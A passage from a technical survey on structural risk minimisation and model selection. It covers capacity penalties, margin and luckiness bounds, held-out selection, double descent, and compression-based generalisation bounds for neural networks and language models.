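Vapnik's formula does not depend on the distribution. The other two penalties fall sharply when the inputs take ten values, because the class can then produce at most 1,024 labelings. On evenly spread inputs, a union of 50 intervals can match about 60% of random labels, so the class has room to overfit, and the random-label penalty is only a little smaller than Vapnik's. Counting labelings gives a much worse result there because its formula contains a factor of 12.

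Refitting a large composite classifier many times may take too much computation. In *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) show how to bound the complexity of a class built by combining simpler functions, using the complexities of its parts. The penalty is less useful for classes that can fit random labels perfectly, as large neural networks often can, because it then equals 1.

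Bartlett and colleagues also prove a version in which the remaining error terms shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n, but its constants are very large. One term is 13,096/n, which is above 1 until there are more than 13,000 examples and larger than the corresponding term of the simpler theorem until there are about 22 million.

### Margins and support vector machines

A penalty based on the margin needs no refitting. If a linear rule labels every training example correctly, its margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. A support vector machine picks the rule with the largest margin. When the weights are scaled so that the nearest example has a sum of +1 or −1, the margin is 1/‖w‖, so maximising it means minimising the norm of the weights. If no rule separates the examples, the machine balances the size of the margin against violations of it.

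The usual account presents this as SRM. *SVM Tutorial*, a set of lecture slides, considers rules that leave a gap of width at least M around the boundary and label only inputs that lie outside the gap and inside a sphere of diameter D. With d features, the VC dimension of these rules is at most

1 + min(d, D²/M²)

If the sphere is ten times as wide as the gap, this number is at most 101, even with a million features. Wider gaps give smaller classes, so the margin seems to define a structure. The slides suggest using the number in place of the VC dimension in the SRM formula. *Multi-class Support Vector Machine with Maximizing Minimum Margin* (2023) still explains support vector machines as reducing a VC-type penalty by minimising the norm of the weights.

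This account is incomplete because SRM needs a structure fixed before anyone sees the data, but whether a rule has a margin of 0.1 on the training set depends on where the training examples fall. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain that a margin bound has to be read as a conditional statement, which would hold if we knew that the classifier would have a certain margin. The user learns the margin only after training, and they add that many people in machine learning are unaware of the problem. The VC argument also applies to rules that leave inputs inside the margin unlabelled, while a support vector machine labels every input.

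Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998), in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, repaired the argument by proving a version of SRM in which the hierarchy may depend on the sample. A luckiness function scores each classifier on the training inputs, and the hierarchy ranks classifiers by their scores. The margin is the main example. A high score must imply that, with high probability, the classifiers scoring at least as high as the chosen one produce only a limited number of labelings on the training and ghost samples together. The union bound over those labelings then works as it did for the VC inequality, and the penalty is small when the chosen classifier scores high on the sample.

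The luckiness method is general in principle, but *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019) points out that few luckiness functions are known apart from the margin and the empirical VC dimension, because the condition on the number of labelings is technical and hard to verify. *Algorithmic Luckiness* extends the method by counting only the classifiers in the class that a particular learning algorithm could have returned.

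For margins alone, MLweb's *Margin-based error bound uniform in the margin* describes a simpler fix, which is to make the bound hold for all margins at once. One way is to choose a list of margins in advance, each half the one before, and give each a share of the failure probability. After training, the user rounds the observed margin down to the nearest one on the list. Rounding reduces the margin by at most a factor of two, and splitting the failure probability adds a small logarithmic term to the bound.

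These repairs make the argument valid but leave the numbers poor. In the margin bound that Bartlett and colleagues use, the training inputs lie within a distance R of the origin, and all but K of the n examples are on the correct side of the boundary by at least γ. Their penalised estimate of the risk is

K/n + 27.18 √( (R²/γ²)(ln² n + 84) / n )

If R is ten times γ, the second term stays above 1 until there are about 28 million examples. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* gives a shorter proof of a much tighter bound, which removes a factor of ln² n from the number of examples required and replaces a constant of about 1,000 with 9 or 18.

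### Turning an error estimate into a penalty

Discrepancy, random labels and margins can each be used to estimate the risk of the classifier that ERM finds in each class. Bartlett and colleagues prove that any such estimate can be used to compute a complexity penalty, as long as it rarely falls far below the true risk.

Let gₖ be the classifier that ERM chooses from class k, and Eₖ an estimate of its expected risk. Suppose there are constants c and m such that, for every class and every ε > 0,

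P( R(gₖ) > Eₖ + ε ) ≤ c exp(−2mε²)

This has the form of Hoeffding's inequality for m test examples, so m is roughly the number of fresh examples that the estimate is worth. The rule is to choose the class with the smallest score

Eₖ + √( (ln k) / m )

The score is the training error plus a penalty, as in SRM, if we define the penalty as

C(k) = Eₖ − Rₙ(gₖ) + √( (ln k) / m )

The first two terms estimate how much gₖ has overfitted, and the last allows for the number of classes. On average over samples, the risk of the chosen classifier is at most

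the smallest value, over all k, of (lowest expected risk in class k + average C(k)), plus √( ln(2ce) / 2m )

(The paper prints ln(ce) in the last term, but its own bound on the failure probability gives ln(2ce).)

The proof has two halves. For class k, the risk exceeds the score by more than ε with probability at most

c exp( −2m(ε + √((ln k)/m))² ) ≤ c exp(−2mε²) / k²

The sum of 1/k² over all classes is below 2, so by the union bound the chosen classifier's risk exceeds its score by more than ε with probability at most 2c exp(−2mε²). Integrating this bound over ε gives the final term of the theorem.

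The other half uses the fact that the chosen score is no larger than the score of any class k, which is the training error of gₖ plus C(k). Since gₖ, chosen by ERM, minimises training error over the class, its training error is no higher than that of b(k), the classifier with the lowest expected risk in the class. b(k) does not depend on the sample, so its average training error equals its expected risk, and the result follows.

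The theorem covers held-out selection when Eₖ is the error of gₖ on m examples not used in training. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the condition with c = 1. The training error cancels, leaving a score equal to the held-out error plus √((ln k)/m). With 2,000 held-out examples, the added term is 0.023 for the third class and 0.048 for the hundredth. Ordinary held-out selection omits this term, which is reasonable when there are only a few classes. The average penalty is the true average overfitting plus the same small term, whereas the other methods can only bound the overfitting from above.

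The constants allow a rough comparison for 10,000 labelled examples:

| Estimate | c | m | Final term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 held-out examples | 1 | 2,000 | 0.021 |
| Fit to random labels | 2 | 1,111 | 0.033 |
| Margin bound | 4 | 866 | 0.042 |
| Maximal discrepancy | 3 | 476 | 0.054 |
| Labelings counted on the sample | 2 | 125 | 0.098 |

The last four have the advantage of leaving all 10,000 examples for training. But their m measures only how much the estimate fluctuates, not its upward bias, and for the margin bound that bias makes the estimate useless at this sample size.

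### Three rules on a problem with a known answer

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, tested penalties against held-out selection on a problem where they could calculate every expected risk exactly. The problem comes from Kearns's analysis of how much data to hold out, with labels that alternate across 100 segments between 0 and 1. Noise reverses each training label with probability 0.2. Class d contains the classifiers that switch label at most d times, and its VC dimension is about d. They devised a fast algorithm that finds the exact ERM classifier in every class, which is possible for very few learning problems. Differences between the methods therefore come only from the choice of d. They measured risk against the noise-free labels and averaged it over ten trials.

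The first rule is a modified form of Vapnik's. With n examples and a training error of r, it minimises

r + (d/n)(1 + √(1 + rn/d))

Vapnik's original penalty multiplies d by ln(2n/d) + 1 wherever d appears. Kearns and colleagues dropped this factor because it made the rule uncompetitive. Given 2,000 examples, a classifier with 100 switches and a training error of 0.2 has a modified penalty of 0.16, for a total of 0.36. With the logarithmic factor, the penalty is 0.55 and the total 0.75. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a training error of about 0.5 and no penalty, so the original rule would select it until there were about 5,000 examples. Without the factor, however, the sum is no longer a guaranteed risk, so the experiment tests a rule inspired by SRM rather than SRM in the strict sense.

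The second rule applies Jorma Rissanen's principle of minimum description length (MDL). It chooses the classifier that gives the shortest description of the training labels. The description consists of the places where the classifier switches, followed by a list of its mistakes. It takes about H(d/n) + H(r) bits per example, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The third is held-out selection, training on 90% of the examples and choosing d by the error on the other 10%.

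| Examples | Lowest risk | Middle | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 | MDL | held-out | modified Vapnik |
| About 1,000 to 2,500 | modified Vapnik | held-out | MDL |
| Above about 2,500 | nearly equal | nearly equal | held-out, slightly |

The values of d that the rules chose explain the order. The modified Vapnik rule chooses too few switches on small samples, and the number rises slowly with sample size, reaching the correct 100 at about 1,500 examples. MDL starts with far too many because, until the sample is quite large, it picks the simplest classifier with no training errors, which fits the noise as well as the true segments.

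We can work out how many switches that takes. Two neighbouring examples in the same segment get different labels if noise has reversed exactly one of them, which has probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Neighbours on opposite sides of a true boundary get different labels if noise has reversed both or neither, which has probability 0.68. With n examples and 100 segments, a perfect fit therefore needs about 0.32n + 36 switches, or 676 for 2,000 examples. Comparing the description lengths shows when MDL changes its choice:

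| Examples | Bits per example, 100 switches | Bits per example, perfect fit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.44 | 0.97 |
| 2,000 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

While MDL fits the noise, its risk stays near the noise rate of 0.2. The risk then drops abruptly as MDL moves to choosing 100 switches. MDL beats the modified Vapnik rule on small samples because too many switches do less harm there than too few.

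Held-out selection approached 100 faster than the modified Vapnik rule did, but it overshot and never quite settled. It stayed fairly close to the best method at every sample size, though it was never the best itself, and it clearly beat each of the other methods where that method was weak.

Without noise, all three rules quickly found the right number of switches, but when 40% of labels were reversed, MDL was still fitting the noise at 15,000 examples.

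Kearns and colleagues tried rescaling the penalties, but no constant they tried worked well at all sample sizes. When they halved the modified Vapnik penalty, the rule did better on small samples, but it then fitted noise, as MDL had, and needed more examples than MDL to recover. When they multiplied the complexity term of MDL by 1.25, the rule chose no switches until it had nearly 2,000 examples. They calculated that a multiplier of 1.0000001 would be enough to cause the same delay.

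### Two problems that a penalty cannot tell apart

Kearns and colleagues then proved that the difficulty extends to every rule that minimises a function of the training error r and the ratio d/n, as long as the function increases with both. For any sample size n, there are two problems such that every such rule does badly on at least one of them. On that problem, the rule's risk exceeds the lowest available by a constant that does not shrink as n grows.

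One problem uses the interval classes again, but the true label is "no" everywhere, so every "yes" label is noise. The best choice is d = 0, but the training error falls steadily as d rises and reaches zero before d = n/2, because the extra switches fit the noise.

The other uses parity functions, which output "yes" if an odd number of the bits in a chosen subset of a string are 1. Class d contains the parity functions that use only the first d bits, and the true function uses the first n/2. Any other parity function disagrees with the true one on half of all strings, so no function in a class with d below n/2 does better than guessing. The training error stays high, with little sign that a larger d would help, until it drops to zero at d = n/2.

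Suppose a rule gets the parity problem right. It must then choose d = n/2, where the training error is zero, over small values of d, where it is high. In the noise problem, the training error is also zero at d = n/2, and adjusting the inputs can make the error at small d even higher than in the parity problem. The rule must therefore reject small values of d again, so it fits noise. A rule that correctly chooses d = 0 in the noise problem fails on parity for the same reason.

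Held-out selection succeeds on both problems, because the extra switches in the noise problem raise the error on held-out examples, and the correct class in the parity problem lowers it to zero.

The theorem has limits, some of which are noted in the original paper. The two problems have to be tuned to the sample size, and few practical learning problems behave as abruptly as parity. The theorem also does not cover penalties based on maximal discrepancy or random labels, which use more information than r and d/n. These penalties can still fail. In the parity problem without the adjustment, the correct class fits random labels with an error of only about 11%, which gives a penalty of 0.78. A rule using this penalty would choose d = 0, where the training error is 0.5 and the penalty is zero.

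### What held-out selection can lose

Kearns and colleagues also bounded the cost of holding data out. Suppose a fraction γ of n examples is held out, and compare the result with any other selection method M that considers a reasonable number of classes. With probability at least 1 − δ,

risk of held-out selection on n examples ≤ risk of M on (1 − γ)n examples + a term of order √( ln(n/δ) / (γn) )

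The proof is that, given the reduced training set, M can only output one of the classifiers that ERM finds on it, and held-out selection comes close to the best of these. Unlike most results in the subject, this one compares the two methods on any given problem, rather than only in their worst cases.

The bound is again numerically loose. With 2,000 examples, 200 of them held out, and 1,800 classes to choose from, the added term is about 0.33 at 95% confidence, even before allowing for noise. The actual loss in the experiments was much smaller.

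The more serious danger is that M could do far better with all n examples than with (1 − γ)n. Losing a tenth of the examples makes little difference if risk falls gradually as data accumulate, but it can make a large difference if risk falls suddenly. For example, 1,000 noise-free examples of a parity function on 950 bits almost certainly identify the function. If we hold out 100, a vast number of parity functions fit the remaining 900 perfectly, and the one ERM picks will almost certainly be wrong half the time. The theorem covers only a single split, and Kearns and colleagues could not extend their proof to cross-validation because its rounds are not independent.

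### The dispute over regression

A later dispute concerned regression, where the task is to predict a number instead of a label. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a widely used 2001 textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, compared SRM with two classical penalties. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a fixed penalty for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty per parameter that grows with the logarithm of the sample size, so it tends to select smaller models when there are many examples. The book concluded that SRM "performs poorly overall".

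Cherkassky and Ma (2003), in *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression*, repeated the comparison and disagreed with the earlier result. They tested linear models, models using a selected subset of the features, and nearest-neighbour methods. SRM beat AIC on every data set and performed about as well as BIC. They attributed the earlier result to a loose interpretation of SRM and faults in how the book applied it.

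In *Note on "Comparison of Model Selection for Regression"* (2003), the textbook's authors, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, acknowledged careless errors in their original simulation, some of which Cherkassky and Ma had found in source code that the three had given them. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman rejected the accusation that they had contrived examples to make SRM look bad. Later printings of the textbook corrected the errors and changed the verdict to "the performance of SRM is mixed".

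The original verdict is therefore weak evidence, but SRM did not clearly win either, because BIC is simpler and did about as well. The results also depended on how each side measured capacity. There is no obvious way to measure it for a method such as nearest neighbours, and Cherkassky and Ma had to propose a new estimate. If experts can apply the same rule to the same data and reach opposite conclusions, ordinary users will find the rule hard to apply reliably. Both sides compared formulas that use only the training data, so the dispute does not show whether held-out selection is better.

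### Choosing a model today

Current advice mostly favours held-out data. Course notes on *model selection* recommend cross-validation for prediction when there are enough examples and computing time, and suggest AIC when either is scarce. They recommend BIC for identifying the true model, because cross-validation can fail to find it even when it is among the candidates. A model with a few unnecessary features may predict almost as well as the true one, so its held-out error gives little reason to reject it.

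Rivals and Personnaz (1999) were among the critics of this advice. In *On Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, they found that cross-validation selected linear models very poorly compared with classical statistical tests, and they recommended such tests for nonlinear models as well. Linear models are a favourable case for the tests because the theory is well understood when the noise is normally distributed. There is no such theory for a complicated classifier trained by an approximate method, but researchers can still count its errors on new examples.

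As with weight decay, users of support vector machines usually choose the size of the penalty for margin violations by cross-validation, not from a margin bound. Because a single training run of a large neural network can be very expensive, developers generally use one fixed validation set instead of retraining for every fold.

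## Large neural networks and the limits of capacity bounds

A validation set is even more important for large networks because capacity penalties are usually uninformative for them. If a class can produce every labeling of the n training inputs, ERM reaches zero training error whatever the labels are. The class has a VC dimension of at least n, and with h = n Vapnik's formula gives a penalty of about √(ln 2 + 1), or 1.30, however large n is. The random-label penalty is exactly 1, so the guaranteed risk is at least 1 under either penalty. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, and often use the word for any bound no better than guessing.

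Applied literally, SRM would never choose a classifier from such a class. With two labels, a rule that always predicts the more common one has a guaranteed risk only slightly above 0.5, so SRM would choose that rule over a network that is nearly always right.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that networks in everyday use belong to classes of this kind. They replaced every label on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 with a random one, then trained standard image networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table shows runs without weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

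| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Every network fitted almost all the random labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted pictures made of random noise. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

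The Inception network had zero training error on both the true and the random labels, so any penalty that depends only on the function class, the inputs and the training error would be the same in both cases. To be valid for the random labels, the penalty must be about 0.9, which makes it useless for the true ones.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that training does not search only a small, simple part of the class, because random labels would then have left a high training error. Explicit regularisation does not account for the results either. Weight decay and random cropping of the pictures together raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them. The same network still fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay, though AlexNet did not.

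Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels to n distinct inputs with d features. The first d weights project the inputs onto a line, where they all take different values. Each of the n hidden units starts to respond at its own point on the line, just before one of the inputs. We can then set the n output weights in order along the line, so that each gives the right output at its own input without changing the output at earlier ones. For 50,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, this takes about 103,000 weights, and the smallest network in the table has nearly twelve times as many.

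### Double descent

In the polynomial example, the error on new points fell until degree 3 and then rose, and SRM looks for a single minimum of this kind. But with many models, the error falls again once the class is large enough to fit the training data perfectly, sometimes below the first minimum. Mikhail Belkin and his colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it to work by Opper and others in 1989.

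Linear models fitted by least squares show how it can happen. Suppose we have n training examples and add features one at a time. With fewer than n features, the model generally cannot fit noisy labels perfectly. With exactly n, usually one set of weights fits everything, including the noise, and some of those weights may have to be very large. With more than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the standard method returns the one with the smallest norm.

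Adding another feature cannot increase this smallest norm, because giving the new feature a weight of zero recovers the old solution. Beyond n features, the training error therefore stays at zero while the weights tend to shrink. A penalty that counts parameters keeps rising, so it cannot predict the second fall in error.

### Capacity measured by the weights

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, argue that the number of parameters was always the wrong measure of capacity and that VC theory explains both descents. While the network is small, adding features increases capacity and reduces the training error. Once the training error is zero, the bound can improve only if capacity falls, and a larger network makes this possible by allowing smaller weights. On this view, the second descent is SRM with a structure ordered by the norm of the weights.

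In one experiment, linear classifiers learned to tell fives from eights using random nonlinear features of 800 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The measure of capacity was one plus the smaller of the number of features and the squared norm of the weights. With least squares, the training error reached zero at about 800 features. The test error fell twice, and the calculated bound followed a similar curve.

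The result supports the norm as a measure of capacity, but Lee and Cherkassky's curve is not a guarantee. They replaced the constants 4 and 2 in Vapnik's bound with 3 and 1, arguing that real data are milder than the worst case. Their capacity formula also requires every input to lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. They scaled each feature to between −1 and 1, but a point with N such features can still be as far as √N from the origin. The norm is also known only after training, so the argument needs the same correction as the margin bounds for support vector machines.

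They blame the poor reputation of VC bounds partly on the use of penalties proportional to √(h/n) where h/n would do. For h/n = 0.1, they compare an excess error of about 10% with one of about 33%. This comparison leaves out the constants and logarithms. At zero training error, their own formula is

(3h/n)(ln(n/h) + 1)

which gives 0.99 for h/n = 0.1. With 800 examples, the bound beats guessing only if the capacity is 31 or less.

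Wilson agrees that counting parameters is a mistake, but disagrees that VC theory explains the results. He argues that a class can be arbitrarily large if the learner prefers its simpler members, a preference he calls a soft inductive bias. His main example is a high-degree polynomial with heavier penalties on higher powers. In his simulations, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, on every problem and at every sample size he tried. It used the higher powers only when the data required them.

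Wilson also reports an effective dimension, calculated with the formula that Guyon and colleagues used for effective capacity in 1991. For an image network and a linear model, it rose until the model fitted the training data and then fell, along with the test error. Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, found a similar pattern with a different formula, which measures how many parameters affect the output near the trained weights. Their measure and the error both fell as networks grew, and both rose when the researchers randomised labels.

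Correlations between complexity measures and generalisation do not always hold across experimental settings. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained over 10,000 networks to test more than 40 complexity measures, and reported surprising failures as well as some promising measures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from theirs. Each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation in at least one experimental setting.

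### When uniform convergence fails for the trained classifiers

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows that capacity bounds can fail to explain generalisation even when we narrow the class as far as possible, to the classifiers that training actually finds.

They first tested bounds that use weight norms by training five-layer networks on MNIST, updating the weights after every example. The test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, but two published bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, because the trained weights moved further from their starting values with more data. Quadrupling the data therefore cut the error by about 45% and multiplied the bounds by at least 2.6. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples.

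They then constructed a linear problem in which they could prove the failure. Each input has a signal part, 2yu, and a noise part. Here y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of squared length 1/n. The noise part consists of D normally distributed features, where D is much larger than n. Each feature has variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise part is close to 32. The weights start at zero, and training takes one step, which sets them to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal weights become 2nu, and the noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise parts, each multiplied by its label.

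The classifier is right when its output multiplied by the true label is positive. This product has two parts:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | about 0 | right |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | right |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | wrong |

With 100 training examples and a million noise features, the noise contribution for a new example has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so it almost never outweighs the signal. The noise contribution is large for a training example because the weights contain that example's own noise.

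Reversing the noise in the whole training set produces a set that is exactly as likely to occur as the original, because normal noise is symmetric. Yet the classifier trained on the original set misclassifies every example in the reversed set, so its empirical risk there is 1 even though its expected risk is almost zero.

Uniform convergence allows us to ignore samples with a total probability of δ, but they must be the same samples for every classifier. Excluding at least one member of every pair, made up of a sample and its reversed set, would take a probability of at least 1/2. If δ is at most 1/4, some pair therefore remains, with a classifier that does well on new cases but fails on the reversed set. The bound has to cover the difference between the classifier's expected risk and its error on the reversed set, so it is at least 1 − ε even if every classifier in the narrowed class has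 an expected risk below ε.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network trained in the ordinary way. The network learned to tell accurately which of two spheres a point lay on, where the spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.1. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these points wrong, even when there were about 60,000 of them. They conjecture that large networks often learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities around the training points, which rarely affect new cases but make uniform convergence fail.

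The main objection is that the gap in these examples is in the harmless direction. The classifier does worse on the reversed sample than on new cases, but a guarantee only needs to rule out a training error that is too far below the error on new cases. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not cover purely one-sided bounds, but reply that existing methods control both directions, that changing this looks difficult, and that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds also fail on their examples. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

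The examples do not contradict the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning a class under every distribution and still not explain why a particular algorithm succeeds on a particular distribution. A held-out estimate works for these examples because fresh noise is almost unrelated to the noise in the weights.

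### No bound is tight for every problem

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a broader limit that applies to every bound calculated only from the class, the training set and the chosen classifier.

Suppose a class shatters d points, inputs are drawn uniformly from those points, the true labeling is chosen at random, and there are n ≤ d/2 training examples. One learner always returns the same classifier, which happens to be the true one, so its risk is zero. Another picks at random from the classifiers that fit the training set. It is wrong on half of the unseen points on average, so its risk is typically at least (d − n)/2d. The training set and the classifier alone are not enough to tell these cases apart, so any risk estimate based only on them must be wrong by at least (d − n)/4d in one case. This lower bound is 1/8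 when n = d/2 and approaches 1/4 as d grows with n fixed.

Knowing which algorithm produced a classifier helps in estimating its risk, but only to a limited extent. If the class is too rich for the amount of data, an algorithm that learns part of it well cannot have a bound that is tight on every problem. For a family of algorithms that learn some parity functions, every estimate of the risk has, on at least one problem, a probability of at least 0.14 of being wrong by at least 0.25.

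A validation set avoids the theorem because it supplies information that is not in the training set. Gastpar and colleagues still see a use for bounds, because a validation score gives little insight into why a method works. They recommend stating the distributions or algorithms for which a bound is meant to be tight. They acknowledge that other researchers may not think it important for a bound to be tight on every problem. A bound can be loose for most classifiers and still be useful if it is tight for the ones that training produces on real data.

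### Description length in place of nested classes

The most successful bounds for large networks take this approach. They use the form of SRM in which every class contains a single classifier f with its own weight, P(f). The weights together are called a prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f satisfies

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √( (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The bound depends on the weight that the prior gives to the classifier found by training, and no longer on the size of the class. A poorly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not invalid.

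To apply this bound to a network, we fix a compression method in advance and give more weight to networks that compress to smaller files. If the compressed file has C bits, ln(1/P(f)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a file of 10,000 bits adds 0.26 to the error bound. The small Inception network, stored at 32 bits per parameter, would take about 53 million bits and add 19. For the bound to be below the 90% error of guessing on CIFAR-10, a network with no training errors must compress to less than about 117,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes.

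This penalty can be smaller for a network trained on true labels than for one trained on random labels. Each random label from ten categories contains log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits of information, so 50,000 of them contain about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces them all almost certainly needs a file at least about that long, which makes its penalty at least √((ln 10)/2), or 1.07, at any sample size. A network trained on true labels may need a much shorter file, because those labels follow patterns.

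PAC-Bayes bounds, which are older than the current interest in deep learning, extend the idea from a single classifier to a distribution Q over classifiers, and bound the average risk of classifiers drawn from Q. The penalty ln(1/P(f)) becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how much more specific Q is than the prior P. Suppose a weight can take about a million (2²⁰) equally likely values, and 4,096 (2¹²) of them work equally well. Specifying one value takes 20 bits, but specifying the whole group takes 8. Networks that still work well after small changes to their weights therefore have smaller penalties.

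Wilson cites a 2022 result that used compression to bound the error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence, far below the 90% error of guessing. However, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, point out that the best image bounds require heavy changes to the training procedure. The guarantee then covers a network trained to be compressible rather than the one people would otherwise have used.

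### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on a token, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave that token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a bound above that is vacuous. The loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the actual token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Researchers therefore cap the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing.

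The tokens in a document depend on one another, so the first bounds for language models treated whole documents as the independent examples. Large models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. To get a bound on the error that was lower than the error of random guessing, researchers had to compress the models so severely that the compressed models produced ungrammatical text.

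Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead, using a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B after storing each parameter in 2 to 4 bits. At 2 bits each, its 70 billion parameters take 140 billion bits. Their data set has 1.2 trillion tokens, so the penalty is about a fifth of the range of the loss.

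The bound covers less than the usual expected risk because it applies when we redraw the next token after contexts already in the data, but not to new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues defend this quantity by showing that an approximation to it has a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by using the fact that losses vary less in better models. Let K be the size of the compressed model in nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) divided by the number of training tokens. The largest term in the penalty is then proportional to K instead of √K. For a typical model with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, K is about 1/9 and the penalty is about 1.8 nats per token. Most of this penalty comes from model size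 and from mixing with uniform guessing.

Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on the Pythia family of open models and found that it improved with model size. At a fixed number of bits per parameter, K does not change as these models grow, but the variation in the loss and the damage from compression both decrease. They also argue that the information in a model grows more slowly than its training data, so bounds should improve further at larger scales.

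*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts a model's active features instead of its parameters. The resulting bounds for two small models are better than random guessing, though only just for GPT-2 Small. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.1 bits and is vacuous.

| Model | Measured loss (bits per token) | Bound | Guessing |
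|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model in Finzi and colleagues' example | 2.9 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| GPT-2 Small, 200,000 calibration examples | 7.4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2B, 200,000 calibration examples | 6.4 | 13.6 | 18.0 |

The description can be much shorter if we keep a pretrained model fixed and count only what is learned afterwards. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies this to choosing a prompt, the instructions given to a model. The penalty still depends on the prior. If all 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 are equally likely, each takes 216 nats to describe, and the penalty with 100 examples is 1.05. With a prior that favours plausible text, at about 2 nats per token, the penalty would fall to 0.46.

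Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the same idea to further training. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, by rewarding answers that a program could check. The tasks were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 438,908 and 2.5 million problems each. They first trained a teacher model without tight limits on size, then trained a student to imitate it using a very small set of adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The search can be as elaborate as we like, because the bound penalises only the length of the final description. With 456,285 problems, an update of 7,000 bits, less than a kilobyte, adds only about 0.07 to the bound.

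The student's guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of its measured accuracy, and 9 to 51 points above the original model's guaranteed accuracy. These are strong results for a method that uses only training data, but the student was weaker than the teacher, keeping 84% to 97% of its performance.

### The same guarantees from held-out data

Zhu and colleagues note that if the evaluation data was not used to choose the model, the compression penalty disappears and only a Hoeffding term remains. They estimated the student's accuracy from a sample of 4,096 training problems. The same number of held-out problems would give a margin of 0.02 with 95% confidence, while using less than 1% of the data in each domain. The guarantee would also apply to the uncompressed teacher, which was more accurate.

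The difference is larger for language-model loss. In Finzi and colleagues' example, the smoothed loss has a range of about 19 bits. Ten thousand held-out tokens, each from a different document, would give a margin of about 0.23 bits, compared with a penalty of 2.6. Testing on these tokens would also measure performance on new contexts, which the token-level bounds do not cover. For the CIFAR-10 network with an error bound of 16.6%, the benchmark's 10,000 test images would give a margin of 0.012 for any network chosen without using them.

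## Whether the method justifies a preference for simplicity

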